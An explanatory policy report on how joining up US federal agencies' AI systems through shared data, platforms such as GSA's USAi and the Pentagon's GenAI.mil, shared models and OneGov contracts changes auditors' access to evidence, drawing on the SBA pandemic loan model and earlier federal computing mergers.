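# How Joining Up Government AI Systems Changes Who Can Oversee Them

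## Who is supposed to check the government's AI systems

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to process benefit claims, look for fraud and help read medical scans. They count each application of AI to one agency task as a use case. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 40 use cases in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 by December 2025, according to congressional testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). GAO is one of several bodies that are supposed to check such systems, along with others in the agencies themselves, the White House and the courts.

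Most federal oversight developed around single agencies that ran their own computers. Agencies are now joining their AI systems together by pooling data, buying the same models, signing common contracts or working on a shared platform, which one agency runs and others use. For example, the General Services Administration runs a platform called USAi for other agencies. Integration means joining separate agencies' AI at any of these layers. It matters to overseers because it can change their access, meaning their legal right and practical ability to obtain evidence about a system, understand the system and report on it independently.

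### A fraud model and the evidence it leaves

In 2020 Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent about $800 billion to small businesses during the pandemic and forgave the loans of businesses that met its conditions. The Small Business Administration (SBA) approved about two thirds of the money before it had full screening in place. It later ran automated checks on 5.1 million loans from the first round, and about 2 million triggered at least one alert, far more than its reviewers could handle.

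In November 2020, SBA and a contractor introduced a machine-learning model. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) describes how the contractor trained it on the results of earlier loan reviews to identify loans that were likely to be forgiven. The model then rated forgiveness applications by fraud risk. For about 92,000 loans rated lower risk, the contractor recommended forgiveness without manual review, despite fraud-related alerts on those loans.

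Were those 92,000 loans sound? An auditor who wants to find out needs most of the following:

- **Purpose documents:** why the agency wanted the model and what it allowed the model to decide.
- **Data:** the past reviews behind the training and the loan files that the model scored.
- **Model version:** which trained model scored which batch, since a retrained one may score the same loan differently.
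- **Settings:** above all the threshold, the score at which a flagged loan skips review.
- **Logs:** automatic records of who used the system, what went in, what came out and what it did.
- **Decisions:** what the agency did with each loan afterwards, and which official answered for it.

A system's settings are easy to overlook. GAO questioned how SBA and its contractor had set the thresholds at which some combinations of alerts stopped triggering a review. Anyone who moves a threshold can change whether thousands of loans are reviewed, even if the model stays the same.

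An agency that built such a model today would have to document more of this. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets agencies' rules for budgets and technology, issued its current AI rules in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact under these rules when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety, and OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must complete an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose and data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop it. The official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model must test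 it from outside, for instance by sending queries and studying the answers.

That signature does not replace the older authorization to operate, in which an official accepts in writing the security risks of an information system before the agency uses it. A system can have a valid authorization and still be bad at spotting fraud.

### The overseers

| Overseer | Works for | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
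| Chief AI officer | The agency | The agency head, and OMB on compliance |
| Privacy officer | The agency | The agency's leadership |
| Inspector general (IG) | The agency, but independently of its managers | The agency head and Congress |
| GAO | Congress | Congress, mostly in public |
| Congressional committees | The House or the Senate | Their chamber and the voters |
| OMB | The President | The President |
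| Courts | The judiciary | The parties, in rulings |
| Claimants, advocacy groups, the press | Themselves | Anyone who will listen |

The chief AI officer is the official closest to the system and probably knows as well as anyone in the agency what AI it runs. This officer keeps the agency's inventory (its list of AI use cases, with a public version), tracks the high-impact ones and may waive a safeguard in writing, but must tell OMB within 30 days. The officer also has to promote AI. *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, a White House fact sheet of April 2025, recasts the job as that of "change agents and AI advocates". Having both duties gives the officer a reason to go easy on a favored project. Privacy officers have the narrower job of ensuring that personal data is handled lawfully. In large agencies, Vought's rules also give privacy and civil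 rights staff a place on the AI governance board, which a deputy secretary or equivalent chairs, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair.

Congress designed inspectors general to be independent of the managers whose programs they audit. When the main statute passed in 1978, a Senate committee objected to audit units that answered to those managers. The Congressional Research Service counts 70 inspectors general in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They hire their own staff, have access to agency records and may take their findings straight to Congress. VA's inspector general did so in October 2025, when she testified to senators about fraud in veterans' benefits (Mason (2025), *Statement of Cheryl L. Mason*). An inspector general's jurisdiction normally covers the programs of one agency or a few related ones, a limit that matters when agencies share systems.

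GAO can look across agencies, and much of its work begins with a request from Congress. The majority party chairs the committees and controls their hearings. A committee's senior minority member, called the ranking member, has much less power to compel anyone but can still ask GAO to investigate. Two House ranking members requested GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026), which returned to the SBA loan model.

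OMB writes the rules, collects the inventories and chairs the council of chief AI officers. It does this on behalf of the President, who runs the agencies it is checking. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive-branch groups with some oversight or advisory role. OMB officials declined to meet the GAO team, which was conducting the review as Congress's auditor.

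Courts act only when somebody sues, and a business or veteran has to suspect that a model played a part before suing over it. Vought's memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a plaintiff has to sue under another law. Everyone else depends on what agencies publish, Freedom of Information Act requests, and asking agencies directly. After VA described a planned tool for finding fraud in disability questionnaires, the veterans' organization DAV wrote to ask how the tool worked and how VA had developed and tested it.

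### Four conditions of access

A place in that table does not guarantee access. An overseer has it only when four conditions hold at once:

1. The overseer knows that the system exists.
2. The overseer has a right to the evidence.
3. The overseer can technically obtain the evidence and interpret it.
4. The overseer can report without anyone removing it or ignoring what it found.

Failing one is enough, and SBA's pandemic lending has examples of how each can fail.

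Overseers can't check an AI system they don't know about. In June 2023 SBA publicly described the loan model as "first of its kind artificial intelligence". Its officials later told GAO that the agency had never had an AI use case and that they no longer considered the model to be AI, although machine learning is AI by statute. The 2026 audit also found that the inventory was incomplete because SBA had not asked about AI outside its chief information officer's office. GAO examined the model anyway, after SBA had complained that an earlier audit passed over its antifraud process. If SBA had not complained, GAO might not have known to ask for the model's records, even though it had the right to see them.

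VA's questionnaire tool is a harder case because it may not be AI. It became public when a VA official mentioned it at a House hearing. *VA's review of disability claims for fraud won't include past filings* (Kime, 2026) reported that VA was building it on a Microsoft analytics program. DAV called it AI, but Task & Purpose's *VA responds to worries about new focus on 'telltale signs' of fraud* quoted a VA spokesman saying it was "not an AI tool". He may well be right, since OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow human-written rules. The warning signs that the official listed, such as a gap in the signature block or an examiner more than 100 miles from the veteran, look like rules of that kind. If so, the tool would fall outside the AI inventory, but veterans would have just as much reason to ask how it selects people.

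An overseer who knows about a system but has no right to its evidence can do little to check it. The VA official told Congress that the tool could analyze about a million questionnaires going back to 2010, while the spokesman said it would look only at future filings. DAV can ask which is true, but an inspector general can inspect the system to find out. Overseers also need rights to data. A committee of 21 inspectors general matched pandemic loan applications against Social Security records, which SBA had no legal access to, and found $5.4 billion in potentially fraudulent applications with questionable Social Security numbers. An auditor without that access could have reviewed all of the loan model's code and still missed the false identities.

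Overseers also need evidence they can use. SBA sent its inspector general almost 3 million fraud referrals from a disaster loan program related to the Paycheck Protection Program. The inspector general's staff told GAO that about 2 million were useless for an investigation because they had too little data, were duplicates or contained errors. Secrecy was not the obstacle, since SBA had sent the material itself. SBA officials said the roughly 54,000 Paycheck Protection referrals they sent did include complete case memos and supporting documents.

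Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. When GAO asked why SBA had published no AI inventory in 2024, officials could not explain because nobody had documented the key decisions and the responsible staff had left. Financial auditors formally report this kind of failure by issuing a disclaimer of opinion, which means they could not get enough information to judge whether the accounts were accurate. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Spring 2026 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) records the agency's sixth disclaimer in a row. Newer AI makes interpretation even harder. Thomas warned that even the designers of generative models may not fully understand how the models produce their outputs, and that the government has a severe shortage of staff with AI expertise.

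The last condition concerns what happens after the audit. A President can remove an inspector general but must first explain the decision to Congress, which expanded the required explanation in 2022. Ignoring an inspector general is easier than removing one. The Small Business Administration's (SBA) inspector general sampled 176 Paycheck Protection loans whose borrowers matched federal lists of people and firms that may be ineligible for payments, and concluded that SBA had wrongly cleared 92 of them. The inspector general recommended that SBA review those 92 again, but SBA's response left the matter unresolved.

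Agencies have a mixed record of following GAO's advice. VA had carried out 28 of the 43 recommendations that GAO made on its disability program from 2021 to July 2026. In December 2023, GAO sent 35 recommendations on federal AI requirements to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by July 2025. GAO's advice can also come too late. SBA had stopped using the loan model by the time GAO published its findings on it in March 2025.

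### What joining the systems could change

There is a good argument that integration helps with all this. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, argues that central access to Social Security identity data lets agencies verify people before paying them and apply the same controls across very different programs. Auditors can also benefit from pooled data. *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the pandemic committee of inspectors general built its own AI engine for preventing fraud and trained it on millions of pandemic payments. If SBA's loan model had run on a well-kept shared platform, an auditor might have found its versions, thresholds and logs in one place and in a familiar format, even if no one at SBA had remembered to list it.

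The same move would have given those records to whoever ran the platform. SBA's inspector general oversees SBA. If another agency or its contractor held the logs, the IG might need their cooperation to see what the model did, even if the IG knew about the model and had a full right to SBA's own files. The operator would also decide how long to keep the logs and how much to record in them. SBA's poor records of its AI left overseers uninformed about one agency, but an operator that kept poor records on a shared platform could leave the overseers of every agency on it uninformed.

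## How separate agency AI systems are being joined together

Agencies can join their AI systems by sharing data, a platform, a model or a contract. Many share several of these, and each kind of sharing puts the evidence about a system in a different place.

### Shared data

On March 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos", meaning records that one agency keeps from others. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) requires agency heads to give officials designated by them or the President full and prompt access to all unclassified records, data and software to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads must also allow those records to be shared and combined within and between agencies, and they had 30 days to rescind internal guidance that prevented this. The order also covers data from every state program that receives federal money. These duties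 apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so agencies must still follow privacy statutes.

An agency can comply with the order by letting another agency query its records or by sending a copy, and the order did not create a single database. Where an auditor has to look depends on which method the agency uses. If another agency queries the records, the agency that owns them can log who looked up what. If the owner sends a copy, the receiving agency holds the evidence, and the copy may go out of date. The order has no rule on who must keep a record of the queries or the copies sent.

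The most specific merger in the order concerns unemployment benefits, which the states pay out. The order entitled the Secretary of Labor to "unfettered access to all unemployment data", including everything then available to the department's inspector general. That wording suggests the inspector general had records the secretary's own staff lacked. If so, the inspector general had pooled the data first for oversight, and the order extended access to the department's managers. The order shows what the White House wanted, but not whether anyone handed over the data.

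In a better-documented merger, inspectors general matched pandemic loan applications against Social Security records. They ran the match themselves, so they knew which records had gone into it. When a program's managers run a match like this, their inspector general has to ask them for the input records and then ask a second agency whether its records were accurate.

The pandemic match is also good evidence for the White House's argument that shared data helps catch fraud. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected that the order goes against good data security practice and helps the administration deport people at the expense of privacy. Both sides could be right, because a record that exposes a false Social Security number can also help officials find a person for another reason. The order allows access only to find waste, fraud and abuse, but nobody can enforce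 that limit without logs of who looked at what. This mattered in 2025, when teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative begun that January, had broad access to agency systems that GAO then set out to audit.

A later president could revoke the order. In December 2025 Representative Houchin introduced a House bill, *H.R. 6749* (2025), to write it into law.

### Shared platforms

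The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and runs services for other agencies, launched USAi in August 2025. It had already built a chatbot for its own staff and replicated that system for others. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) describes three parts:

- **Chat:** an assistant that gives employees access to models from several companies.
- **API:** an application programming interface, through which an agency's own software can send requests to a model without anyone typing them.
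- **Console:** a control panel where an agency decides who may use which model, compares models and tracks costs.

GSA signs a memorandum of understanding with each partner agency and sets up a separate environment for it, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*.

GSA first presented USAi as a stopgap for testing models. In FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025), GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said that the agency did not want to be in this business long term and expected the market to take over. By December he had told FedTech that USAi was "designed to be incorporated into operational and production settings". This matters to overseers because a system in daily use produces evidence about how an agency treated people, not just the evidence about a model that a test mostly produces.

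More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA almost certainly planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, for a total of a little over 40. *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) quoted GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, as saying "another 16" in a speech on June 11. MeriTalk (2026) gave the number as 60 in its report of the same speech, but "sixteen" and "sixty" are easy to mishear. A week later, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cited MeriTalk as the source for 16, which suggests that MeriTalk had corrected its figure.

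*USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported in September that GSA had begun to list a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" for USAi. GSA gave Will no details of the new pricing.

#### What GSA can see

According to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, USAi records users' prompts, the responses, uploaded documents, web searches, ratings and IP addresses, and the model requested in each API call.

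A partner agency can see how often its staff use the tools, which models they choose, how much this costs, and what kinds of tasks each part of the agency uses AI for. Its administrators can also open the logs of prompts and responses for a limited time.

GSA says it does not read the content agencies put into USAi. In early 2026 Whitman told reporters that this data was completely private to each agency. According to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says*, he said GSA works with information on which agencies are adopting the tools, what they use them for, how many users they have and how the tools affect their missions. GSA also evaluates the models and shows agencies the results. The privacy policy states that the USAi team "does not own or manage a Partner Agency's interaction data", meaning the prompts, responses and files.

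GSA has not clearly said that its staff can't read the prompts other agencies enter into USAi. Even if an agency owns and manages its data, a technician elsewhere may be able to open it. A privacy impact assessment of GSA employees' own use of USAi lists the platform's operator among the recipients of interaction data, for operation, security and support (GSA, 2026). GSA is both operator and customer in this case, so the assessment doesn't prove that GSA staff can read another agency's prompts, but the same office operates the platform for everyone. GSA's *USAi System Rules of Behavior* warns all users that "authorized personnel" may log, monitor and audit everything they enter and receive, without specifying whose personnel. The agreements between GSA and its partners would probably settle the question.

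GSA's documents also appear to conflict on what private companies receive. According to the privacy policy, model vendors have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. According to the assessment, "AI service providers" receive prompts and responses to process them, under contracts that forbid training on government data. Both would be accurate if the service providers are cloud companies that host the models and the vendors are the companies that developed them. An auditor would want to confirm this before deciding whom to ask for records.

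The bigger problem for auditors may be that logs are deleted before an audit begins. GSA keeps raw prompts and responses from its own staff for 30 days, then deletes or sanitizes them, and it keeps redacted versions for analysis. For partner agencies, the policy specifies only "a limited period of time" before automatic deletion. The policy lists audits by inspectors general and GAO as a use for the logs, but such audits often come years later. GAO published its findings on SBA's loan model more than four years after SBA began using it. The logs will last that long only if someone exports them, and GSA makes individual users responsible for exporting anything that counts as a federal record.

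Auditors would need help even within the 30 days, because GSA's assessment lists five roles with access to its USAi environment, from ordinary users to platform administrators, and none is for an auditor. Some of the security evidence is also held outside that environment, which relies on the core platform and on GSA's cloud infrastructure, security center and login system for some of its safeguards. These are inherited controls, which an agency counts as met because the provider of a shared system says it operates them. When the Department of Veterans Affairs or any other agency inherits a control from USAi, GSA holds the evidence that the control works.

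#### The Pentagon's version

GenAI.mil is much larger. The Defense Department announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that this growth took place over the platform's first six months. In September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The department's chief digital and AI office set up a task force to speed adoption (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

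The three models have approval to handle sensitive but unclassified data, while national security agencies exchange models for classified work under separate arrangements. GenAI.mil connects parts of a single department, so the Defense Department's inspector general can investigate both its users and its operator. On USAi, a partner agency's inspector general oversees the users and GSA's inspector general oversees the operator.

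### Shared models

Two agencies can use the same model without sharing data or even knowing that the other uses it. OpenAI and Google supply models to both USAi and GenAI.mil, though the versions may differ. ChatGPT Mil, for example, is adapted for the military. If a model tends to misread a certain kind of document, that flaw could appear in many agencies at once, and each might treat it as a local problem.

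The developer holds much of the evidence about such a model, including how it trained the model and what it changed between versions. GSA also holds some from testing each model before offering it on USAi, a process that includes three evaluations, according to FedScoop. This testing spares small agencies from running the same tests, but any problem GSA misses will reach all of them.

Models also change quickly. Whitman said in 2025 that a new model that might outperform the others came out every week. Customers sometimes drop a model for reasons unrelated to quality. Early in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge later ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal. Any office that had relied on the company's Claude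 models would have lost the easiest way to repeat its earlier results. An auditor who wants to rerun a decision needs the same version of the model, and the operator of a shared platform can withdraw that version from every agency on the same day.

### Shared contracts

GSA's OneGov initiative, which began in April 2025, negotiates with technology companies as if the whole government were one customer. Washington Technology's *GSA is eyeing OneGov savings beyond software and tech, official says* (2026) reported that roughly two dozen firms were participating in July 2026. A GSA official said agencies had placed over 120 orders for AI under the agreements, making services available to almost 3.4 million users, though the number who used them may be much lower. GSA also says it has identified $1.15 billion in savings, but this covers ordinary software as well as AI.

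Under OneGov, agencies get the same prices and terms but place their own orders, so the records are kept in several places. GSA has the master agreement, and each agency has its own order. GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" is for "super intelligence", GSA's new term for AI) directs agencies to a reseller for most of the big models, so the reseller also has records. The vendor has its own record of what the agency used.

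Many of the first deals cost agencies almost nothing, and Google still offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have switched to charging by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*; Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

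A metered bill could help an auditor find unlisted AI use, for example when an agency lists no AI use cases but pays for millions of tokens a month. A flat fee of 47 cents per agency wouldn't help, because it would be the same whether one person used the model or ten thousand did. However, the research firm Gartner complained that vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens, so auditors may struggle to verify the token counts. A bill also doesn't show what the model was asked to do. For that, an agency may need the vendor's logs, and its contract determines whether it can demand them. In October 2026, GSA issued new AI terms for its contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

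### The government's case

GSA officials argue mainly that separate systems waste effort. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said that the usual approach leads to inconsistent pilot projects, with "a lot of government agencies solving the same problems over and over". In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, Bracken (2026) reported Palmer's claim that USAi saves each agency months of purchasing and security approval. He said GSA does the boring work once, and agencies can then "just rapidly turn the key".

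A shared platform can also give agencies better models. Whitman told MeriTalk (2026) that many agencies have contracts with only one or two large cloud providers, which limits the models they can use. This matters most to small agencies, one of which told GSA it could not have had these capabilities without USAi.

The security argument is more mixed. GSA encrypts USAi's data, requires more than a password to log in and keeps each agency's data separate. A small agency might not do any of this as well on its own. But a serious weakness in the core platform could expose all of its customers, and they couldn't fix it themselves. Whitman conceded that agencies on a shared service "don't have full control over it".

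Nearly all of this evidence comes from the officials who run USAi and now charge for it. It seems plausible that one security approval costs less than 40 separate ones, but GSA's claims of time saved are hard for outsiders to check. Whitman has said of the return on giving every employee a chatbot that "fundamentally, we don't know". He has also said that GSA owes the public a report on whether USAi is succeeding.

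Palmer said that GSA is standardizing telemetry, the data that a system automatically reports about its use. This could also help auditors by giving them logs from 40 agencies in one familiar format.

### Why was this claim flagged?

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a federal benefit shortly after she marries and changes her name. The agency's software flags her claim as possible fraud and stops the payment. She complains, and the agency's inspector general tries to find out why the software did this.

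Suppose first that the agency built the whole system itself. Its software compared her name with the name on her earlier claim, and a small model gave the new claim a fraud score of 0.72. The agency reviews every claim that scores above 0.70. The claims office gives the inspector general her file and the reviewer's decision, and the technology office supplies the model, the threshold and the log. The inspector general's staff can then rerun the model with the same name on both claims. If the score falls to 0.41, they know the name change caused the flag.

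Now suppose the agency has joined its system to others. The software compares her name with Social Security records and finds a mismatch. It sends a summary of the claim through USAi's API to a vendor's language model, with instructions to rate the risk of fraud. The model returns "high", and the software stops the payment. GSA's own programs already call language models from inside their applications, according to GSA's compliance plan, though for tasks such as drafting procurement documents.

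| Evidence | Who holds it if the agency built everything | Who holds it in the joined system |
|---|---|---|
| Her claim and the final decision | Claims office | Claims office |
| The record that did not match | Claims office | Social Security Administration |
| The matching rule, instructions and threshold | Technology office | Technology office |
| What the model received and answered | Technology office | GSA's platform, unless the agency exported the logs |
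| The exact model and later changes to it | Technology office | The vendor |

Once the systems are joined, five offices in four organizations must release evidence, up from two offices in the same agency. A sixth is added if a separate cloud company hosts the model and has its own logs. The agency's technology office may have kept a copy of what it sent to the model, in which case the inspector general would not need to ask GSA for it, but joining the systems does not guarantee that the office kept one.

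Each of the new offices can answer only part of the question. Social Security can confirm that its record still had the old name, but not whether the mismatch mattered. GSA may be able to recover the request and the answer. The vendor can identify the model, but without the agency's instructions it doesn't know what "high" was supposed to mean. Even with all five pieces, the rerun is less conclusive than before, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The inspector general's staff would have to run it many times with each name and compare how often the model returned "high".

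Suppose the logs last 30 days, as they do for GSA's own staff, and the complaint reaches the inspector general on day 60. Unless somebody exported the model's answer in the first month, it would have been deleted. The inspector general then could not show what the model had received or answered, even if the remaining four offices cooperated fully.

Adding offices also raises the chance that at least one will fail to produce usable evidence. If each had a 90 percent chance of producing it, independently of the others, the inspector general would get the full trail 81 percent of the time from two offices and 59 percent of the time from five. The 90 percent figure is hypothetical, and real failures are unlikely to be independent, but the chance of collecting every piece would still fall as the number of offices grows.

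A shared platform can reduce the number of offices that a government-wide auditor has to ask. If 25 agencies each ran their own platform, GAO would have to ask 25 technology offices which models they use and how heavily. If those agencies used USAi instead, GAO could get much of that information from GSA alone. But GSA leaves each agency to manage its own prompts and responses, so GAO would still have to go to all 25 agencies to find out what they had asked the models to do.

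## What earlier mergers of government computing did to oversight

Federal agencies have been joining up their computing, or trying to, since the 1960s. Four cases bear on what auditors face now: a proposed national data center, the matching of records between agencies, the central control of computer buying and data centers, and a shared sign-in service called Login.gov. They suggest a rule that is about half right. A merger helps overseers if a law makes every agency report in the same way, and hurts them if agencies sharing a system take its provider's word for how well it works.

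### The National Data Center

In April 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed that the government create a national data center for research. The committee counted 20 statistical agencies with more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and complained that researchers had trouble even learning what data existed. The Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, then set up a task force, which endorsed the center in October 1966 and gave it eight jobs, including keeping an inventory of all available government data. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) follows the proposal to its defeat.

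Congress could also have used that inventory, though the task force intended it for researchers. But members of Congress mostly saw the center as a danger to privacy. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject, worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials added more information on individuals. The center's supporters could not explain how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. One of them, Edgar Dunn, later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". In 1968 the subcommittee recommended postponing the center until someone had worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970 OMB had stopped working on it.

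The records therefore stayed in separate agencies, where Congress could learn little about them. A Senate subcommittee under Sam Ervin spent four years surveying the agencies and found 858 data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. Ervin complained of "evasion, delay, inadequate and cavalier responses", and some agencies never replied. A national inventory might have made the survey easier, but a statistical center probably would not have listed the data bank on protest groups that Gallagher was asking the Army about in 1970.

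In 1974, GSA, which now runs USAi, was planning FEDNET, a computer network for many agencies to share. Vice President Gerald Ford said privacy protections were not yet strong enough to stop officials from using it to "probe into the lives of individuals", and the project failed.

Congress passed the Privacy Act the same year. The Senate report on the bill argued that dividing power among agencies "promotes accountability and is most conducive to legislative oversight". Ervin's survey fits poorly with that claim, because the divided agencies had stalled or ignored a Senate subcommittee for years. Keeping records apart makes it harder for one official to assemble a complete file on someone, but it doesn't help Congress find out which files exist.

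The act dealt with that problem by making agencies list their files. According to the text published by the Department of Justice, an official who willfully keeps a system of records on individuals without publishing the required notice commits a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $5,000. The Central Intelligence Agency can exempt its systems from much of the act, but it must still publish most of the notice. Agencies must also notify Congress and OMB before they create a system of records or change one significantly. This gave Congress something like the inventory Ervin's staff had struggled to compile, without moving any data.

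### Computer matching

The Privacy Act did not stop agencies from comparing records with each other. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare ran welfare rolls against the federal payroll to look for employees drawing benefits improperly, and other matches followed. Agencies usually justified them under the act's exception for "routine uses" of data. As Kraus recounts, *Look* magazine had already pointed out in 1968 that agencies able to match their files had a national data center in practice, even without an official one.

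Congress responded in 1988 with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which amended the Privacy Act. It specifies that nothing in it authorizes a national data bank on individuals. That is weaker than a ban, and most of the law instead sets conditions for each match. An agency may hand over records for a matching program only under a written agreement that covers, among other things:

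- the purpose of the match and the legal authority for it
- each data element, and roughly how many records the agencies will compare
- the expected results, including a specific estimate of any savings
- how the agencies will verify the results, secure the records and eventually destroy them
- GAO's right to any of the recipient's records that it needs to check compliance.

The agencies must send the agreement to two congressional committees and then wait 30 days before it takes effect. The agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be extended once, for up to a year. Before 1988, an auditor might have had to piece this information together from two agencies' files. Now the auditor can start from one document, which must cover the same points every time.

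Every agency that takes part in matching must also have a Data Integrity Board of senior officials, which approves the agreements and reviews the programs each year. The statute requires each board to include the agency's inspector general, if it has one, but does not allow the inspector general to be chairman. POGO's *Data Matching Barriers Prevent Inspectors General from Reaching Full Potential* incorrectly describes the seat as optional. The seat lets an inspector general see a proposed match before it begins. It also makes the inspector general help approve programs that the same office may later audit, which may be why Congress ruled out the chair. POGO's larger complaint was that the law hindered inspectors general who wanted to run their own matches, and Congress later exempted them from its matching rules.

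OMB can overrule a board that rejects an agreement. To do so, its director must find that the match is lawful, likely to be cost-effective and in the public interest, and must tell the two committees 30 days before the decision takes effect. This keeps the final decision inside the executive branch but gives Congress time to object.

The law also protects the people in the records. Before an agency suspends or cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it must independently verify the information, tell the person what it found and allow time to contest it, usually 30 days. A board can waive the verification for some basic data that it has good reason to trust, but not the notice. In the earlier example of the woman who changed her name, these rules would probably have barred the agency from stopping her payment because of the Social Security mismatch alone.

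The 1988 law required OMB to combine the boards' reports into a single report to Congress, every year at first and then every two years. Congress gave up that overview in 1998 when it repealed the requirement, according to the amendment notes reproduced by Counsel Stack. Each board still reports to its agency head and OMB, and must give the report to anyone who asks, so an outsider can still collect all the reports by asking one agency at a time. The matching rules remain in force and limit the data sharing that President Trump ordered in 2025.

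### Computer buying and data centers

The Brooks Act of 1965 put GSA in charge of buying general-purpose computers for the whole government. An agency that wanted to buy its own needed GSA's permission, so officials outside the agency could look at a purchase before it happened. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 repealed this arrangement, returned the buying to the agencies under OMB's supervision, and required each major agency to appoint a chief information officer.

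Agencies went on to build many separate data centers. OMB's count of federal data centers rose from 432 in 1998 to 1,100 in 2009, and OMB found that some servers used as little as 5 percent of their capacity. In 2010 OMB told agencies to start closing and combining them. Congress put this into law in 2014 with the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA). As GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2023) explains, the act required 24 agencies to give OMB an inventory of their data centers, a plan for consolidating them and regular figures on progress and savings. OMB had to publish goals and results, and GAO had to review the inventories every year.

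By 2018 agencies had closed 6,250 of their 12,166 data centers, according to MeriTalk. The total of 12,166 was eleven times OMB's count for 2009, mainly because OMB had started to include server rooms of any size. Agencies reported $6.6 billion in savings from 2012 to 2021.

Because every agency reported the same measures, outsiders could compare them. In 2015, the House Oversight Committee began publishing a scorecard about twice a year that gave each agency letter grades. The scorecard took much of its data from the IT Dashboard, OMB's public website on technology spending. HUD's *FITARA score 14*, a copy of the 2022 edition, includes a grade based on the share of an agency's current software projects that the agency certified it was developing in small steps. Seventeen agencies received an A on this measure, and Transportation and Treasury failed.

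The committee could also use grades to push for changes inside an agency. The House Oversight Committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018) lowered the overall grade of any agency whose chief information officer did not have the proper reporting line. Members kept holding hearings, and at one in the U.S. House of Representatives, a member estimated that it was about the 15th on this law. GovCIO Media's *Energizing Sustainable Change with GSA's Data Center Optimization Initiative* reported that every agency eventually earned an A for data centers and that the committee dropped the category.

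This is the best evidence that uniform reporting helps overseers, but it has serious weaknesses. The agencies supplied the figures. GAO compared their inventories with their plans and with the IT Dashboard, but it did not visit the data centers or independently verify the savings. Those savings include "cost avoidances", meaning future spending that an agency says it has prevented, which is hard to check. The software grade also relied on self-reporting, since agencies earned it by certifying their own projects.

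OMB could also change what agencies had to count, and in 2019 it narrowed the definition of a data center. GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2020) warned that this removed about 2,000 facilities from the reporting rules, although many would keep operating and each was a possible way in for an attacker. GAO asked OMB to have agencies keep reporting them, and OMB did not say whether it agreed. By 2021, according to HSToday, agencies had left about 4,500 facilities out of their inventories because of the new definition, and OMB still had not acted. Agencies had closed only 102 data centers in 2019, but a reader who saw the inventories shrink could easily have thought they had closed many more.

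Published figures at least let outsiders find mistakes, including GAO's. Its 2023 report gives agencies' planned savings for 2022 as $131 million in the text but $281 million in a table. The lower figure seems to omit the Social Security Administration's goal of $150 million, which is almost exactly the difference.

The reporting did not last either. FITARA's data center provisions lapsed in October 2022. In October 2026, GAO's *IT Dashboard* found that selected agencies' ratings of their technology investments did not fully consider the risks. *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the government was also shutting down the website that publishes those ratings. A month later, James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat from Virginia, called for the incoming majority to bring back the scorecards, according to *Walkinshaw wants congressional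 oversight to include FITARA reboot* (Wakeman, 2026).

### Login.gov

GSA runs Login.gov so that people can use one account to sign in to many government websites. An agency that buys this service gets the result of an identity check that GSA's staff designed and ran, whereas it could inspect every step of a check it ran itself.

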